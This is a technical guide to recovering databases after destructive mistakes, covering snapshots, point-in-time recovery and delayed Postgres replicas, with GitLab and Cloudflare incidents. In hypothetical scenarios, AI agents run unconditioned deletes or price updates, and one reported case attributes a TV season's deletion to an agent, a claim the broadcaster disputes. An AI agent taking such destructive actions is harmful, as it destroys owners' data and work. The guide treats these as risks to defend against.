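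A similar argument followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping website and app. Nolan reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Amazon conceded that its systems had let the mistake have a "broader impact than it should have".

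### Reverting the code does not bring back the data

Suppose the shop's accountant asks about the loyalty points two days after the release. A developer reverts the agent's commit, and the pipeline installs the old program on all thousand servers. If the revert restores only the program, the old code queries a database column that no longer exists, and customers' account pages fail, leaving the shop worse off than before the revert.

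The developer can write another migration to put the column back, but it will be empty. Git has every earlier version of the script that created the column, but not the 50,000 point balances, which were only ever in the database. The shop has to restore the balances from a backup made before the release.

On Kubernetes, too, reverting a commit may not restore deleted data. By default, Kubernetes deletes a disk it created for a program when the program's claim to that disk is removed. If a controller prunes the claim and a developer then reverts the commit that caused this, the program comes back with a new, empty disk. Blended Labs' quick recovery is therefore a poor guide to recovering a pruned database.

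Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 shows the difference. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new automatic task that was supposed to remove address prefixes (blocks of internet addresses) for customers who had asked Cloudflare to stop handling them. The task requested a list of prefixes, but it left blank the value of the filter for those awaiting deletion. The server therefore ignored the filter and returned all the prefixes, and the task began deleting them. This was much the same error as the shop's `DELETE` without a condition.

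The faulty code had been in the repository for 15 days before its release. Cloudflare's tests covered the steps customers take to manage prefixes, but not a task that changed customers' data by itself. The test data was also not realistic enough to reveal the error. The task started at 17:56 UTC and worked through the list gradually. When an engineer stopped it at 18:46, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes that customers had brought to Cloudflare, which made the customers' services at those addresses unreachable.

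Stopping the task ended the deletions but did not restore the deleted prefixes. Most only had to be announced to the internet again, by Cloudflare or the customer, and about 800 were back by around 20:20. The other 300 or so had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to recover those settings and send them to every machine on the network, which took until 23:03, more than four hours after the deletions stopped.

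The task was meant to replace a risky manual job, as part of the same programme that brought staged rollouts to configuration. Tuber and Trumic promise a circuit breaker that would halt changes that withdraw or delete prefixes too quickly or too broadly. They also plan to keep snapshots of the configuration so engineers can restore a working version almost instantly. They don't mention an AI agent, but an agent could easily write the same query.

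For databases, paddo recommends adding the new structure before removing the old one, and keeping both working long enough to reverse the change if needed. The shop could have first released the program without the loyalty code and kept the column for a few months. During that time a revert would have worked, and the accountant's question would have come before the migration.

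## What can snapshots save, and when do they fail?

If the shop had taken a snapshot of the database disk just before the migration, it could have copied its customers' loyalty points back. Even a very large disk takes only seconds to snapshot, because the system copies nothing at first.

### Copy-on-write on a disk of six blocks

A disk stores data in numbered blocks of equal size. Suppose a disk has six blocks containing A to F, and the shop takes a snapshot at noon. The system creates an empty save area and an empty table. The first time a program overwrites a block after that, the system copies the old contents to the save area, records their position in the table, and only then writes the new contents. Engineers call this method copy-on-write.

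| Time | Event | Live disk | Save area | Extra copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The shop takes the snapshot | A B C D E F | Empty | None |
| 12:10 | A clerk's edit changes block 2 | A X C D E F | B | One block |
| 12:20 | The clerk changes block 2 again | A Y C D E F | B | None |
| 12:30 | An agent fills blocks 4 to 6 with garbage | A Y C ? ? ? | B D E F | Three blocks |
| 12:40 | The shop restores the snapshot | A B C D E F | No longer needed | Four blocks back |

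The first write to a block requires one read and two writes instead of one write. Later writes to the same block require only one write, because the noon contents are already saved. When someone reads the snapshot, the system looks up each block in the table. It fetches B, D, E and F from the save area, and A and C from the live disk, where they haven't changed.

A restore copies the saved blocks back, so the time it takes depends on how much has changed rather than the size of the disk. It also undoes the clerk's edit. To keep the edit, the shop can open the snapshot as a second disk beside the live one and copy back only the damaged files.

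*Device-mapper snapshot support*, a page of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes one such system, which copies only the chunks of data that change, stores them on a separate device and can merge them back into the original. Its snapshots are writable, so an engineer can test a repair on one without changing the live disk.

The save area is usually smaller than the disk, and if it fills up, the snapshot becomes useless. The kernel documentation advises owners to monitor the free space and expand the area before it fills. In the example, a save area of three blocks would have been ample for the clerk's edits but too small once the agent started writing garbage. A snapshot can therefore fail in the kind of accident it is meant to protect against. Deleting files needs much less space, because it usually changes only the blocks that list the files. The contents stay where they are until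 other files reuse the space, and the system saves them then.

Owners can also choose a snapshot with less overhead that keeps part of its records in memory, but it does not survive a restart. Some file systems, such as ZFS, avoid the extra copying by writing new contents to a free block and leaving the old block unchanged. The old blocks take up room on the live disk until the owner deletes the snapshot.

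### Snapshots of a program in mid-write

A snapshot records what is on the disk, but a running program also holds recent changes in memory. If the system takes the snapshot without notifying the program, the result is crash-consistent, meaning it looks like the disk after a sudden power cut.

Suppose a customer's order changes two pages of the shop's database, one with the order and one with the stock count. If a snapshot is taken at noon, when the order page has reached the disk but the stock page is still in memory, it contains the new order and the old stock count. The snapshot also includes Postgres's write-ahead log, which lists both changes. When Postgres starts from the snapshot, it replays the log and corrects the stock count, as it would after a power cut. If the transaction had not committed by noon, the order would not appear.

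The repair only works if the snapshot captures the data and the log at the same instant. If they are on two disks and the system snapshots the disks a second apart, the data and the log may not match, and the database may be corrupt. Programs without a log are at risk even on one disk. A snapshot taken while such a program is saving a document may contain the first half of the new version and the second half of the old one.

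For an application-coordinated snapshot, the backup software first signals the program to write its changes to disk and pause, or to enter a special backup mode. It then takes the snapshot and lets the program continue. The pause is usually short, but each program has to support the procedure. A crash-consistent snapshot is normally good enough for a Postgres database on a single disk. Coordination is more useful when the data is in several places, for example when the database lists product photos that the shop stores on another disk. Without it, the restored database may list photos that are missing from the restored disk.

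### How much work does a restore lose?

If the shop takes a snapshot every *h* hours and an error happens *t* hours after the latest one, restoring that snapshot loses the last *t* hours of writes. The loss is at most *h* hours, and it averages *h*/2 if errors are equally likely at any time. The table assumes the shop takes 40 orders an hour.

| Snapshot interval | Worst case | Average | Orders lost on average |
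|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 480 |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours | 120 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 5 |

Errors are more likely at some times than others. If an agent works from 09:00 to 17:00 and the only snapshot is at 02:00, an error occurs 7 to 15 hours after the snapshot, or 11 hours on average. Moving the snapshot to 09:00 reduces the average gap to 4 hours without adding another snapshot. Taking a snapshot just before each risky task reduces the gap to almost nothing, which is the idea behind snapshots of an agent's workspace.

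The formula also assumes that the shop notices the error at once. If the shop keeps accepting orders for *d* hours before noticing, restoring the whole disk discards those orders too, and the average loss rises to *h*/2 + *d*. With hourly snapshots and a five-hour delay, almost all of the loss comes from the delay, so more frequent snapshots would hardly help. The shop would do better to copy only the damaged tables back from the snapshot.

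Frequent snapshots also slow the disk down. In the kernel's design, each snapshot has its own save area. If the shop keeps 24 hourly snapshots, the first write to a block that hasn't changed all day makes the system save the block's old contents 24 times. Newer designs let snapshots share saved blocks.

### When the disk goes, the snapshot goes too

After the agent's error in the six-block example, the save area held B, D, E and F. The only copies of A and C were on the live disk. If that disk had failed, the snapshot would have lost a third of its blocks, which often makes a file system unreadable. Keeping the save area on a separate device doesn't prevent this.

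A snapshot of this kind therefore protects against commands that change data on the disk, such as `rm -rf` or a `DELETE`, but not against a hardware fault or a command that deletes the volume itself. A cloud provider may also delete snapshots along with their database, as AWS does with automated backups by default. To survive the loss of the disk, the shop has to copy the whole snapshot to another machine or storage service.

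### GitLab, 31 January 2017

GitLab.com hosts code repositories. In early 2017 it kept their issues and comments, along with user accounts, in a Postgres database of around 300 gigabytes, on a primary server called db1 with a single replica, db2. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how an engineer erased the database. Times below are in UTC.

1. At about 17:20, an engineer took a snapshot of the live database and loaded it into the staging environment. A scheduled job did this every night at 01:00, but the engineer wanted fresher data to test a way of spreading the database's load.
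2. From about 19:00, the load on the live database rose sharply. GitLab suspected spammers. Part of the load came from a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account, because a troll had reported the employee for abuse and nobody had looked closely at the report.
3. By about 23:00, db2 had fallen so far behind that db1 had already discarded parts of the log that db2 still needed. GitLab kept no archive of the log, so the engineers had to rebuild db2 from scratch.
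4. An engineer emptied db2's data directory and started `pg_basebackup`, a program that copies the whole database from the primary. It hung without a useful message. The engineers raised a limit on replication connections, and then had to lower another setting before Postgres would restart, but the program still hung.
5. At about 23:30, an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files behind on db2, and deleted the data directory again. The command ran on db1. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped it.

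`pg_basebackup` had probably not been stuck. It waits silently until the primary starts sending data, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the official manual made this clear, and a colleague who knew it was not there that night. In an account published the next day, GitLab (2017) adds that the wait can last up to ten minutes, that the engineer had meant to stop work at around 23:00 local time, and that about 4.5 gigabytes were left when the deletion stopped.

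Replication did not spread this deletion, because the engineer removed the files through the operating system. A working db2 would have kept the whole database, but the engineers had just cleared it. They typed the deletion command only because they were repairing replication. The two servers' names differ by one character, and an agent with a shell open on each could make the same mistake.

The engineers then looked for other copies.

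| Copy | What they found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's S3 storage | An empty bucket |
| Disk snapshots at Microsoft's Azure cloud | Active for the file servers, but not for the database servers |
| Nightly snapshot for staging | Almost 24 hours old |
| Snapshot taken by hand for staging | About six hours old |

The exports had failed because GitLab's database ran Postgres 9.6, but the export job used the export program from version 9.2, which stops with an error when run against a newer database. GitLab's software package chose the version by looking in the database's data directory. The job ran on an application server, which had no such directory, so the package defaulted to 9.2. The job sent an email about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the sender authentication that GitLab's domain required, so nobody knew the exports were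 failing. GitLab also deleted old exports automatically, so it may have kept removing good exports while no new ones arrived.

GitLab had left out the Azure snapshots because it assumed its other backups were enough. It also distrusted the snapshots, since restoring one to a server in a different storage account could take days and had once taken over a week.

The staging snapshots worked as intended, and GitLab restored the site from one of them, so its first account was slightly too harsh in concluding that "out of five backup/replication techniques deployed none are working reliably". But GitLab had designed the snapshots for testing. Without the load-balancing experiment, the newest copy would have been from 01:00, and GitLab would have lost over 22 hours of data, close to the worst case for a daily snapshot.

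### Eighteen hours to copy a database

The engineer made the snapshot in very little time, but GitLab needed until the next evening to restore it. GitLab could have quickly restored a snapshot that was still on db1, but the usable copy was in staging, which ran on cheap, slow disks in a different region. The engineers had to move the whole data directory from there to production. GitLab says the provider limited these disks to around 60 megabits a second and there was no way to upgrade them in place. The disks slowed the transfer, not the network or the processors.

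GitLab says the copying took around 18 hours. According to the first account, engineers connected the staging data to db1 at 00:55. The restored database was ready at 17:00, so the copying probably took closer to 16 hours. At a steady 60 megabits a second, 300 gigabytes would take only about 11 hours, which suggests that the disks were often slower than that.

The staging copy also lacked the webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify other websites when something happens in a project. GitLab strips them from staging so that tests don't send real notifications. The engineers built a second database from the original snapshot, exported the webhooks from it and loaded them into production. They also moved every counter for new records forward by 100,000 to avoid reusing numbers. They finished by about 18:00.

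GitLab lost everything written to the database between 17:20 and the deletion. It estimates the damage at roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The repositories and wikis were on separate storage and survived. GitLab used them to re-create the lost projects in a basic form, without their issues or merge requests.

Afterwards, GitLab took snapshots of the database every hour instead of every day, which reduced the average loss from 12 hours of data to 30 minutes. It also planned to make the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using. It decided against blocking dangerous commands, arguing that a safer version of `rm` would protect only against that one mistake, not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. That is a good argument for putting recovery first, but a team that lets an agent run commands unsupervised has reason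 to block dangerous commands as well.

### A television season, October 2026

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company had allegedly let the agent into the server that held the season. According to the summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the whole project was beyond recovery and many hundreds of days of work were lost. Tom's Hardware covered the story in English that month in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

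The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about an AI agent. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the AI claim disputed that same day. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first said it was unclear what had happened, according to Gil's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (2026). TV4 later told Aftonbladet that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at the production company, Mastiff, and "not AI". Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reports the same finding.

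TV4's finding is better evidence than the original claim, because it comes from a named broadcaster and nobody has publicly supported the claim. But TV4 has published no details, and companies sometimes describe an agent's deletion as human error when a person gave the agent too much access, as Amazon did with Kiro. Until someone produces evidence that an agent was involved, this case belongs with the human errors.

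Nobody disputes that the backup failed. Lindqvist called this the big problem, because the editors now have to cut the season again from the start. The raw footage survived, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. Footage is a poor substitute for a backup of the edit because it preserves none of the editors' decisions. Those decisions usually take up far less space than the footage, because an editing program mostly stores a list of which pieces to show and when. Frequent copies of the project files would probably have cost little to store, and with the footage intact, they could have saved most of the work.

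### Testing whether a backup can be restored

GitLab had set up scheduled exports, automatic alerts and a storage bucket, but it had no exports. Its engineers found that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. A team can check a backup in several ways, and each finds faults that the previous one misses.

| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
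| The job sends an alert when it fails | Errors in the backup program | Alerts that never arrive, as at GitLab |
| A monitor looks for a recent file of normal size | An empty bucket or tiny files | A large file that is corrupt |
| A program restores the backup to a new server | Corrupt files, wrong versions, missing keys | A perfect copy of an emptied table |
| A program queries the restored data | Missing tables and out-of-date contents | Damage to a few rows |
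| Staff rehearse a full recovery and time it | Slow disks and unclear instructions | Faults that appear after the rehearsal |

The monitor in the second row is more reliable than the alert in the first, because it raises an alarm when evidence of success is missing. A job that crashes, never starts or can't send email would still trigger it.

GitLab now tests the backups of its main databases every day by restoring them. An automated job loads a backup into a new database server, replays the log to a chosen moment and runs queries to check the restored data. In 2017, such a test would have failed on the first day the export program had the wrong version, when older exports were probably still in the bucket.

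Every hour, GitLab restores a randomly chosen snapshot of a disk that holds Git repositories and checks it for recent commits. If one of 50 such disks had faulty snapshots, these tests would have a 38% chance of finding the fault within a day and a 97% chance within a week. Random testing is therefore a reasonable alternative to testing every disk each hour, provided GitLab keeps good snapshots for longer than a week.

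GitLab also holds quarterly "Game Days," in which staff respond to a simulated disaster. They measure each procedure's recovery time and recovery point against the company's targets. A drill like this could have revealed in advance that copying the database back from staging would take most of a day.

The restored copies contain real customers' data, so they need the same access restrictions as the live database. They also need to be blocked from contacting customers, or a test may send thousands of old notifications. GitLab does not run automatic restore tests on its object storage, which holds files such as uploads, because that storage keeps earlier versions and uses soft deletion, which hides deleted files for a period before removing them. That is sensible for a single deleted file, but recovering a few million files deleted by an agent requires a script that finds the right version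 of each. A Game Day would be a good time to write that script.

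## How do point-in-time recovery and delayed replicas work, and how fast are they?

The shop's nightly backup holds the customer table as it stood at 02:00. Postgres recorded every change between then and the agent's `DELETE` at 15:00 in its write-ahead log. If the shop has kept that log, it can use point-in-time recovery, which means loading the backup and replaying thirteen hours of changes, stopping just before the deletion. The shop then gets back the table as it stood at 14:59 instead of 02:00, but recovering a very large database this way can take most of a working day.

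A delayed replica reaches the same state faster. It is a running copy of the database that replays the log a fixed number of hours late, so after an error there is no backup to load and usually less log to replay.

### From the base copy to 14:59

According to PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, the shop must already have a base copy of all the database's files and an unbroken series of log files that begins no later than the copy did. Making the base copy may take hours, and the database keeps changing meanwhile, so the copied files don't quite match one another. Replaying the log corrects this, as it does after a power cut. An export of the tables can't serve as the base copy because it lacks the disk pages that the log refers to.

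Postgres writes its log in 16-megabyte files and normally reuses the old ones. With archiving turned on, it runs a command that copies each full file to other storage before reusing it. A file can take hours to fill on a quiet database, so owners can make Postgres start a new one at least every minute or so. If the copying fails, Postgres keeps the files and tries again. Unless someone fixes the problem, the disk may eventually fill up and the database shut down, although it loses no committed transactions.

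After the clerk notices the empty table at 15:20, the recovery goes like this:

1. The engineers stop the damaged database and save any log files that haven't reached the archive yet.
2. They load the 02:00 base copy onto a server.
3. They set 14:59 as the recovery target and give Postgres the command that fetches files from the archive.
4. They start Postgres, which fetches the log files in order and repeats the changes in them. It stops at the first transaction that committed after 14:59.
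5. They check the data while customers are still locked out. If the replay went too far, they have to load the base copy again, because Postgres can't replay its log backwards.

The target doesn't have to be a time.

| Recovery target | How the engineers find it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A time | From application logs or the people involved | A safety margin costs some good writes |
| A named restore point | Someone created it before the risky work | It exists only if someone planned ahead |
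| A transaction number | From the server's log | Postgres doesn't log these numbers by default |
| A log position | From the server's log or a tool that reads the write-ahead log | Finding it takes longer |

PostgreSQL's manual describes only times and named restore points as "very usable" recovery targets, because no tool reliably identifies the right transaction. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) presents transaction numbers as more practical, and recommends logging them for statements such as `DROP TABLE`. Named restore points would suit agents well, because the program that runs the agent could create one before each risky task, and nobody would have to work out afterwards when the task began.

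Recovery to a target time can stop close to the error. FromDual's *Artificially Delayed Replication with PostgreSQL* recovers a table after a wrong `UPDATE` overwrote all 673 rows. The target was a round minute shortly before the error, so the recovery lost five good rows, or five seconds of data.

Once the shop reopens from the 14:59 state, its database has two histories, one with the deletion and one without. Postgres calls these histories timelines and puts each one's number in the names of its log files so that new files don't overwrite old ones. Suppose that the next day the shop needs an address change made at 15:10, when the damaged database was still running. The engineers can load the base copy on a spare server, replay the old timeline to 15:11 and look up the address.

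### Loading a large database takes hours

Recovery time is mainly the time to load the base copy plus the time to replay the log since then. In 2018, GitLab needed about five hours to fetch a base copy of roughly 2 terabytes. By September 2021 its database was about 14 tebibytes, according to GitLab's *PostgreSQL Backups*. GitLab expects a restore to load 1.5 to 2 tebibytes an hour, so the base copy alone would take seven to nine hours. That is longer than in 2018, even though loading had become at least four times as fast, because the database had grown more than sevenfold.

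GitLab makes a base copy every day at midnight UTC, so recovering from an error late in the evening means replaying almost 24 hours of log. In June 2020, a working day produced 1.5 to 2 tebibytes of log. More frequent base copies would leave less to replay, but making one puts a heavy load on the disks and took about nine hours in 2021.

Point-in-time recovery also restores all the databases on a server together. To recover a single table, the shop has to load everything onto a spare server and copy the table from there. In January 2020, GitLab's engineers needed a disk of at least 6,000 gibibytes for this.

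A single missing log file stops the replay, so the shop can't restore any later moment from that base copy. To catch such gaps, GitLab runs its restore tests at two times of day. One starts late in the morning, when the new base copy should be ready, and replays only a little log. The other starts just after midnight, before there is a new base copy, so it replays about a day of log and would stop at any missing file.

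Even at GitLab's 2018 speed, a 50-gigabyte database would load in under eight minutes. A company with a database that small has little reason to pay for a faster method, provided it has tested the procedure.

### A replica that runs eight hours late

A transaction that commits on the primary at time *X* becomes visible on a delayed replica at *X* + *d*, where *d* is the delay. If the shop sets *d* to eight hours, the replica at 15:20 shows the data as it was at 07:20, with all the customers still in the table. The deletion will appear there at 23:00.

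The shop can use the time until then as follows:

1. An engineer pauses replay on the delayed replica. It keeps its present state for as long as the investigation takes, if its disk has room for the log that piles up.
2. The engineers work out when the deletion happened, set a recovery target just before it and remove the delay.
3. They restart Postgres, which replays the log at full speed and pauses at the target.
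4. They export the missing customers and load them into the live database, or they promote the replica and make it the new primary.

If the shop notices an error *t* hours after it happened, a replica running *d* hours behind the present is still *d* − *t* hours before the error, so the shop has that many hours of log to replay. In the example, that is eight hours minus 20 minutes, or 7 hours and 40 minutes. If *t* is greater than *d*, the replica has already applied the deletion, and the shop has to restore from a base copy.

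The later people notice an error, the less time it takes to repair, as long as they notice it before the delay runs out. GitLab describes the log to replay as a fixed eight hours, but that is the maximum, which applies when someone notices the error at once.

### GitLab's deleted label, October 2018

In October 2018, a user deleted a label from `gitlab-ce`, a project on GitLab.com. Labels sort issues and merge requests by topic, and deleting this one also removed its links to every issue and merge request that carried it. Creating a new label with the same name would not have restored those links, which were gone from the live database.

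GitLab had a replica with an eight-hour delay. The engineers paused it as soon as they heard of the deletion and set the recovery target to 09:25 UTC on 12 October, shortly before they suspected the deletion had happened. If they had chosen too late a time, the replica would have replayed the deletion too, and they would have had to start again, perhaps from a base copy. After the replay, they exported the deleted label and its links from the replica and imported them into the live database.

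The replay took 50 minutes at 110 gigabytes of log an hour, so it covered about 92 gigabytes. The whole repair took 90 minutes from the start of the work. Fetching the base copy would have taken about five hours before any replay could begin.

GitLab hasn't said how long after the deletion it paused the replica, but those 92 gigabytes covered at most eight hours of activity. Replay therefore took at least 6.25 minutes for each hour of log. At that speed, replaying a full day of log would take at least two and a half hours, and recovery from a base copy would take at least seven and a half hours in the worst case. The table uses the same speed for the shop's replica.

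| The shop notices the error after | Log left to replay | Replay time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 7 hours 40 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 2 hours | 6 hours | 38 minutes |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 25 minutes |
| 7 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 9 hours | None | Too late, because the replica has applied the error |

With a delay of 24 hours, the shop could still save its data after noticing the error the next morning. But if it noticed the error at once, the replay would take two and a half hours instead of 50 minutes. The replica also has to store more log while it waits. Postgres allows delays of up to 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, or just under 25 days, according to postgresqlco.nf's *recovery min apply delay*.

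GitLab says a delayed replica doesn't replace backups, which it still needs if a data centre fails or if corruption goes unnoticed for days. It keeps its backups for 90 days. The replica also tests the archive that point-in-time recovery depends on, because it constantly reads from it. If a log file is missing or corrupt, the replica falls further behind than it should, and GitLab's monitoring detects the extra lag.

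### One accidental promotion in March 2026

GitLab still uses an eight-hour delay, according to *Deleted Project Restoration*, its instructions for engineers. It now has three delayed replicas because it has split its data into three databases, Main, CI and Sec. Engineers almost always have to bring all three replicas to the same point in time. Otherwise the CI database, which records automated builds and tests, might list builds for a project that doesn't exist in Main.

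The engineers last validated the procedure in an incident on 25 March 2026, with 15:40 UTC as the target time. The procedure is more complicated than it was in 2018. They first have to stop Patroni, the program that manages the Postgres servers, because it overwrites the recovery settings at every restart. They also have to turn off a second program that would reset the configuration, and silence the alerts for lagging replicas.

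When a replica reaches its recovery target, Postgres logs a hint that names the command for resuming replay. That command does resume replay after a simple pause, but at a recovery target it promotes the replica, which can then no longer follow the primary. During the March incident, someone accidentally promoted the Sec replica this way, and GitLab had to rebuild it. To move the target forward by a few minutes, engineers have to change the target setting and restart Postgres.

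The hint says that the command will promote the replica, but it is easy to misread during an incident. The risk is greater when an agent carries out the recovery, because agents often follow such hints, as Madden argues about `CASCADE`.

For the Sec database, GitLab's engineers created a new replica from a disk snapshot taken before the deletion, then replayed the archived log up to the target point. GitLab says this can be faster than replaying many hours of log on a delayed replica, and it leaves the existing replica untouched in case something goes wrong.

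### Only commits wait

GitLab's 2019 article reproduces the part of Postgres's source code that creates the delay. The replica runs it on every log record before replaying that record:

1. If the record is anything other than a commit, the replica replays it immediately.
2. If it is a commit, the replica reads the time that the primary wrote into it and adds the delay.
3. If that time has passed on the replica's own clock, the replica replays the commit. If not, it waits.

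Postgres replays its log strictly in order, so a delayed commit holds up everything after it. On the shop's replica, the last ordinary transaction before the agent's `DELETE` is due to commit just before 23:00. The replica then marks all 50,000 rows as deleted, but they stay visible until it replays the `DELETE`'s commit at 23:00. Autovacuum's clean-up of those rows comes later in the log, so the replica can't replay it before that commit.

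A difference between the two servers' clocks shortens or lengthens the delay, but this hardly matters when the delay is several hours. The time the log spends on the network counts towards the delay.

The rule also works for `DROP TABLE` and `TRUNCATE`, because Postgres deletes a table's files only when it replays the commit. More generally, nobody can see the effects of the other records until the commit arrives, according to Postgres's documentation (reproduced on postgresqlco.nf).

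### A dropped database is only partly protected

That justification fails for `DROP DATABASE`, which removes a database and all its tables. In the mailing-list thread *PITR failing to stop before DROP DATABASE*, a Postgres developer admits that this command "cheats" by deleting all the files before committing. The log therefore lists the deletion before the commit, and nothing makes a delayed replica wait before applying the deletion. Shin (2026), in *[PATCH] Add recovery boundary WAL record for database and tablespace commands*, reports that the replica removes the database's folder as soon as it reads that record, long before the delay expires.

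How much protection remains depends on how often the server commits transactions. Suppose an agent drops the shop's database at 15:00, and the last transaction before that committed at 14:00. A replica with an eight-hour delay waits at the 14:00 commit until 22:00, then reads on and deletes the files an hour before the drop is due. If nothing had committed since 06:00, no commit would be holding the replica back, and it would delete the files at 15:00. On a server that commits many transactions a second, the delay shortens by only a fraction of a second.

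Point-in-time recovery has a related fault, because Postgres compares a target time only with commits and cancelled transactions. Steele reproduced it in February 2025 in *Bug in recovery of drop database?*. He noted the time, dropped a test database and restored the server to that time. The database was still in Postgres's list, but its files were gone and nobody could connect to it. When he created a table between noting the time and dropping the database, the recovery worked, because Postgres now had a commit to stop at before the drop.

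Steele considers the fault hard to trigger on a database with normal activity. He learned of it because users like to test recovery by dropping a database on an otherwise idle server. Such a test can fail even though the same recovery would probably succeed in production.

Log positions avoid the problem, because Postgres can stop at a position without waiting for a commit. AWS's *Using delayed read replicas for Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL disaster recovery* demonstrates this by recovering a dropped database, with its files, to a log position from about four minutes before the drop. AWS adds that readers can use a target time instead, but that is risky for `DROP DATABASE`. The printed log shows only queries and a failed login between that position and the drop. If no other transaction committed in those four minutes, a target time just before the drop would have left a database without files.

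Shin proposes writing a timestamped record before each step that Postgres can't reverse, so that both a target time and a delay would take effect before that step. The proposal also covers commands that create or remove tablespaces, which are folders where Postgres can store data on other disks. Another developer had called an earlier idea for a fix "not a trivial change". In late November 2026, the proposal was still waiting for review and was aimed at version 20, according to its patch tracker entry, *Add recovery boundary WAL record for database and tablespace commands* (Shin, 2026). Version 19 had come out on 19 November (PostgreSQL, 2026). Until a fix is released, an engineer who learns of a dropped database should pause the delayed replica at once and use a log position as the recovery target.

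### Delayed replicas on Amazon RDS

AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL* lists the limits of the managed version. The delay can be at most 24 hours. Delayed replication works on recent releases of Postgres 14 to 17, but not with Aurora, logical replication or Multi-AZ clusters, which keep their servers in several data centres. RDS removes delayed replicas during a major version upgrade, and the owner has to recreate them afterwards. The shop would have no delayed replica during such an upgrade, and InCommon lost its data during an upgrade.

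Promotion is the most dangerous step. When an owner promotes a delayed replica on RDS, the replica immediately applies all the log it is still holding, regardless of the delay. An engineer who sees the empty customer table and promotes the replica right away deletes the customers there too. Before promoting it, the engineer has to set a recovery target so that replay stops ahead of the deletion.

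AWS writes that owners can recover "within minutes". In its blog demonstration, a user dropped the database at 22:14, and the replica reached the target at 23:24. The replay covered only about 200 megabytes of log, so nearly all of those 70 minutes went to other steps, such as finding the log position, changing the settings and restarting the replica. The demonstration didn't need to be fast, but GitLab spent 40 of the 90 minutes of its repair on work other than replay. Practice and a prepared script would therefore probably save more time than a faster disk.

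A delayed replica can also endanger the live database. After a restart, the replica stops receiving new log until the delay has passed. The primary keeps that log for it and, in the worst case, runs out of storage. AWS advises owners to set alarms and limit how much log the primary keeps. Knizhnik (2019) proposed a change to Postgres to address this, but the developers sent it back for more work in 2020 and haven't adopted it. GitLab avoids the problem by having its delayed replicas fetch their log from the archive, so they don't depend on the primary.

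The main cost of a delayed replica is a second database server running all the time, with storage for a full copy of the data and for the waiting log. If the shop wrote as much log as GitLab did in 2020, a 24-hour delay would require another 1.5 to 2 tebibytes of disk. The server isn't much use for everyday queries because its data is hours old. But staff can use it to compare yesterday's data with today's without restoring anything, which AWS recommends for investigating suspicious changes.

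Teams that run Postgres on Kubernetes can set up the same feature with one line of configuration. CloudNativePG's *Replica clusters* also uses an eight-hour delay as its example.

MySQL has a similar setting, `SOURCE_DELAY`, set in seconds. The replica fetches the log immediately but waits before starting each transaction, so `DROP DATABASE` is delayed too. In MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of rows, the owner can delay one member of a group of replicas. That member must not be eligible to become primary, and the delay must be shorter than the period the group's operation log covers, or the log entries it needs will be gone before it applies them.

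### Going back or repairing

Once the delayed replica or the spare server has replayed changes up to 14:59, the shop has an intact copy of the database from before the damage. It can switch to that copy, which discards every write since 14:59, or copy the lost data from it into the live database.

Suppose an agent was meant to set the price of one product to €10 at 15:00, but its `UPDATE` had no condition and changed every product. A clerk notices at 18:00. The shop takes 40 orders an hour, so it has taken 120 since the mistake. Switching to the old copy would correct the prices in one step, but it would also delete those 120 orders, which customers have paid for and some of which may already have shipped.

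To keep the orders, the engineers can export the old prices and compare each with the current one.

| Price at 14:59 | Price at 18:00 | Probable reason | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| €25 | €10 | The agent's statement changed it | Set it back to €25 |
| €25 | €27 | A clerk has changed it since | Leave it |
| €25 | No such product | A clerk has removed the product since | Leave it |
| No such product | €18 | A clerk has added the product since | Leave it |

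Copying all the old prices back would undo the clerk's change from €10 to €27. The comparison prevents this by restoring a price only where the current value is still the one the agent wrote. The script also needs an exception for the one product that was meant to cost €10. If a clerk deliberately set another product to €10 in the afternoon, the script would wrongly revert that price too, so someone should look through the list before it runs.

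Correcting the price list doesn't change the orders that customers already placed at the wrong price. The shop has to decide whether to honour them, and no database feature can help with that. Switching to the old copy would erase the shop's record of these orders without cancelling the payments.

If rows were deleted, the shop has to restore the customers before their orders because of the foreign key. Some customers may have registered again in the meantime, and someone must then merge their two accounts.

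Such repairs range from easy to very laborious. GitLab's label was an easy case because it involved only one record and its links, and the linked issues and merge requests all still existed. Restoring a deleted project on GitLab.com takes four to six days of work over five to ten days, even when a delayed replica supplies the old state within hours. GitLab has to export the project's issues, merge requests and members from the old copy and import them as a new project with a new number. A script then restores details that the export leaves out, such as the creation date and who wrote each issue. The code comes from separate backups of the file servers, and container images and files produced by automated builds are not recovered. GitLab therefore tells its engineers to refuse requests to restore projects unless GitLab caused the loss or a manager intervenes.

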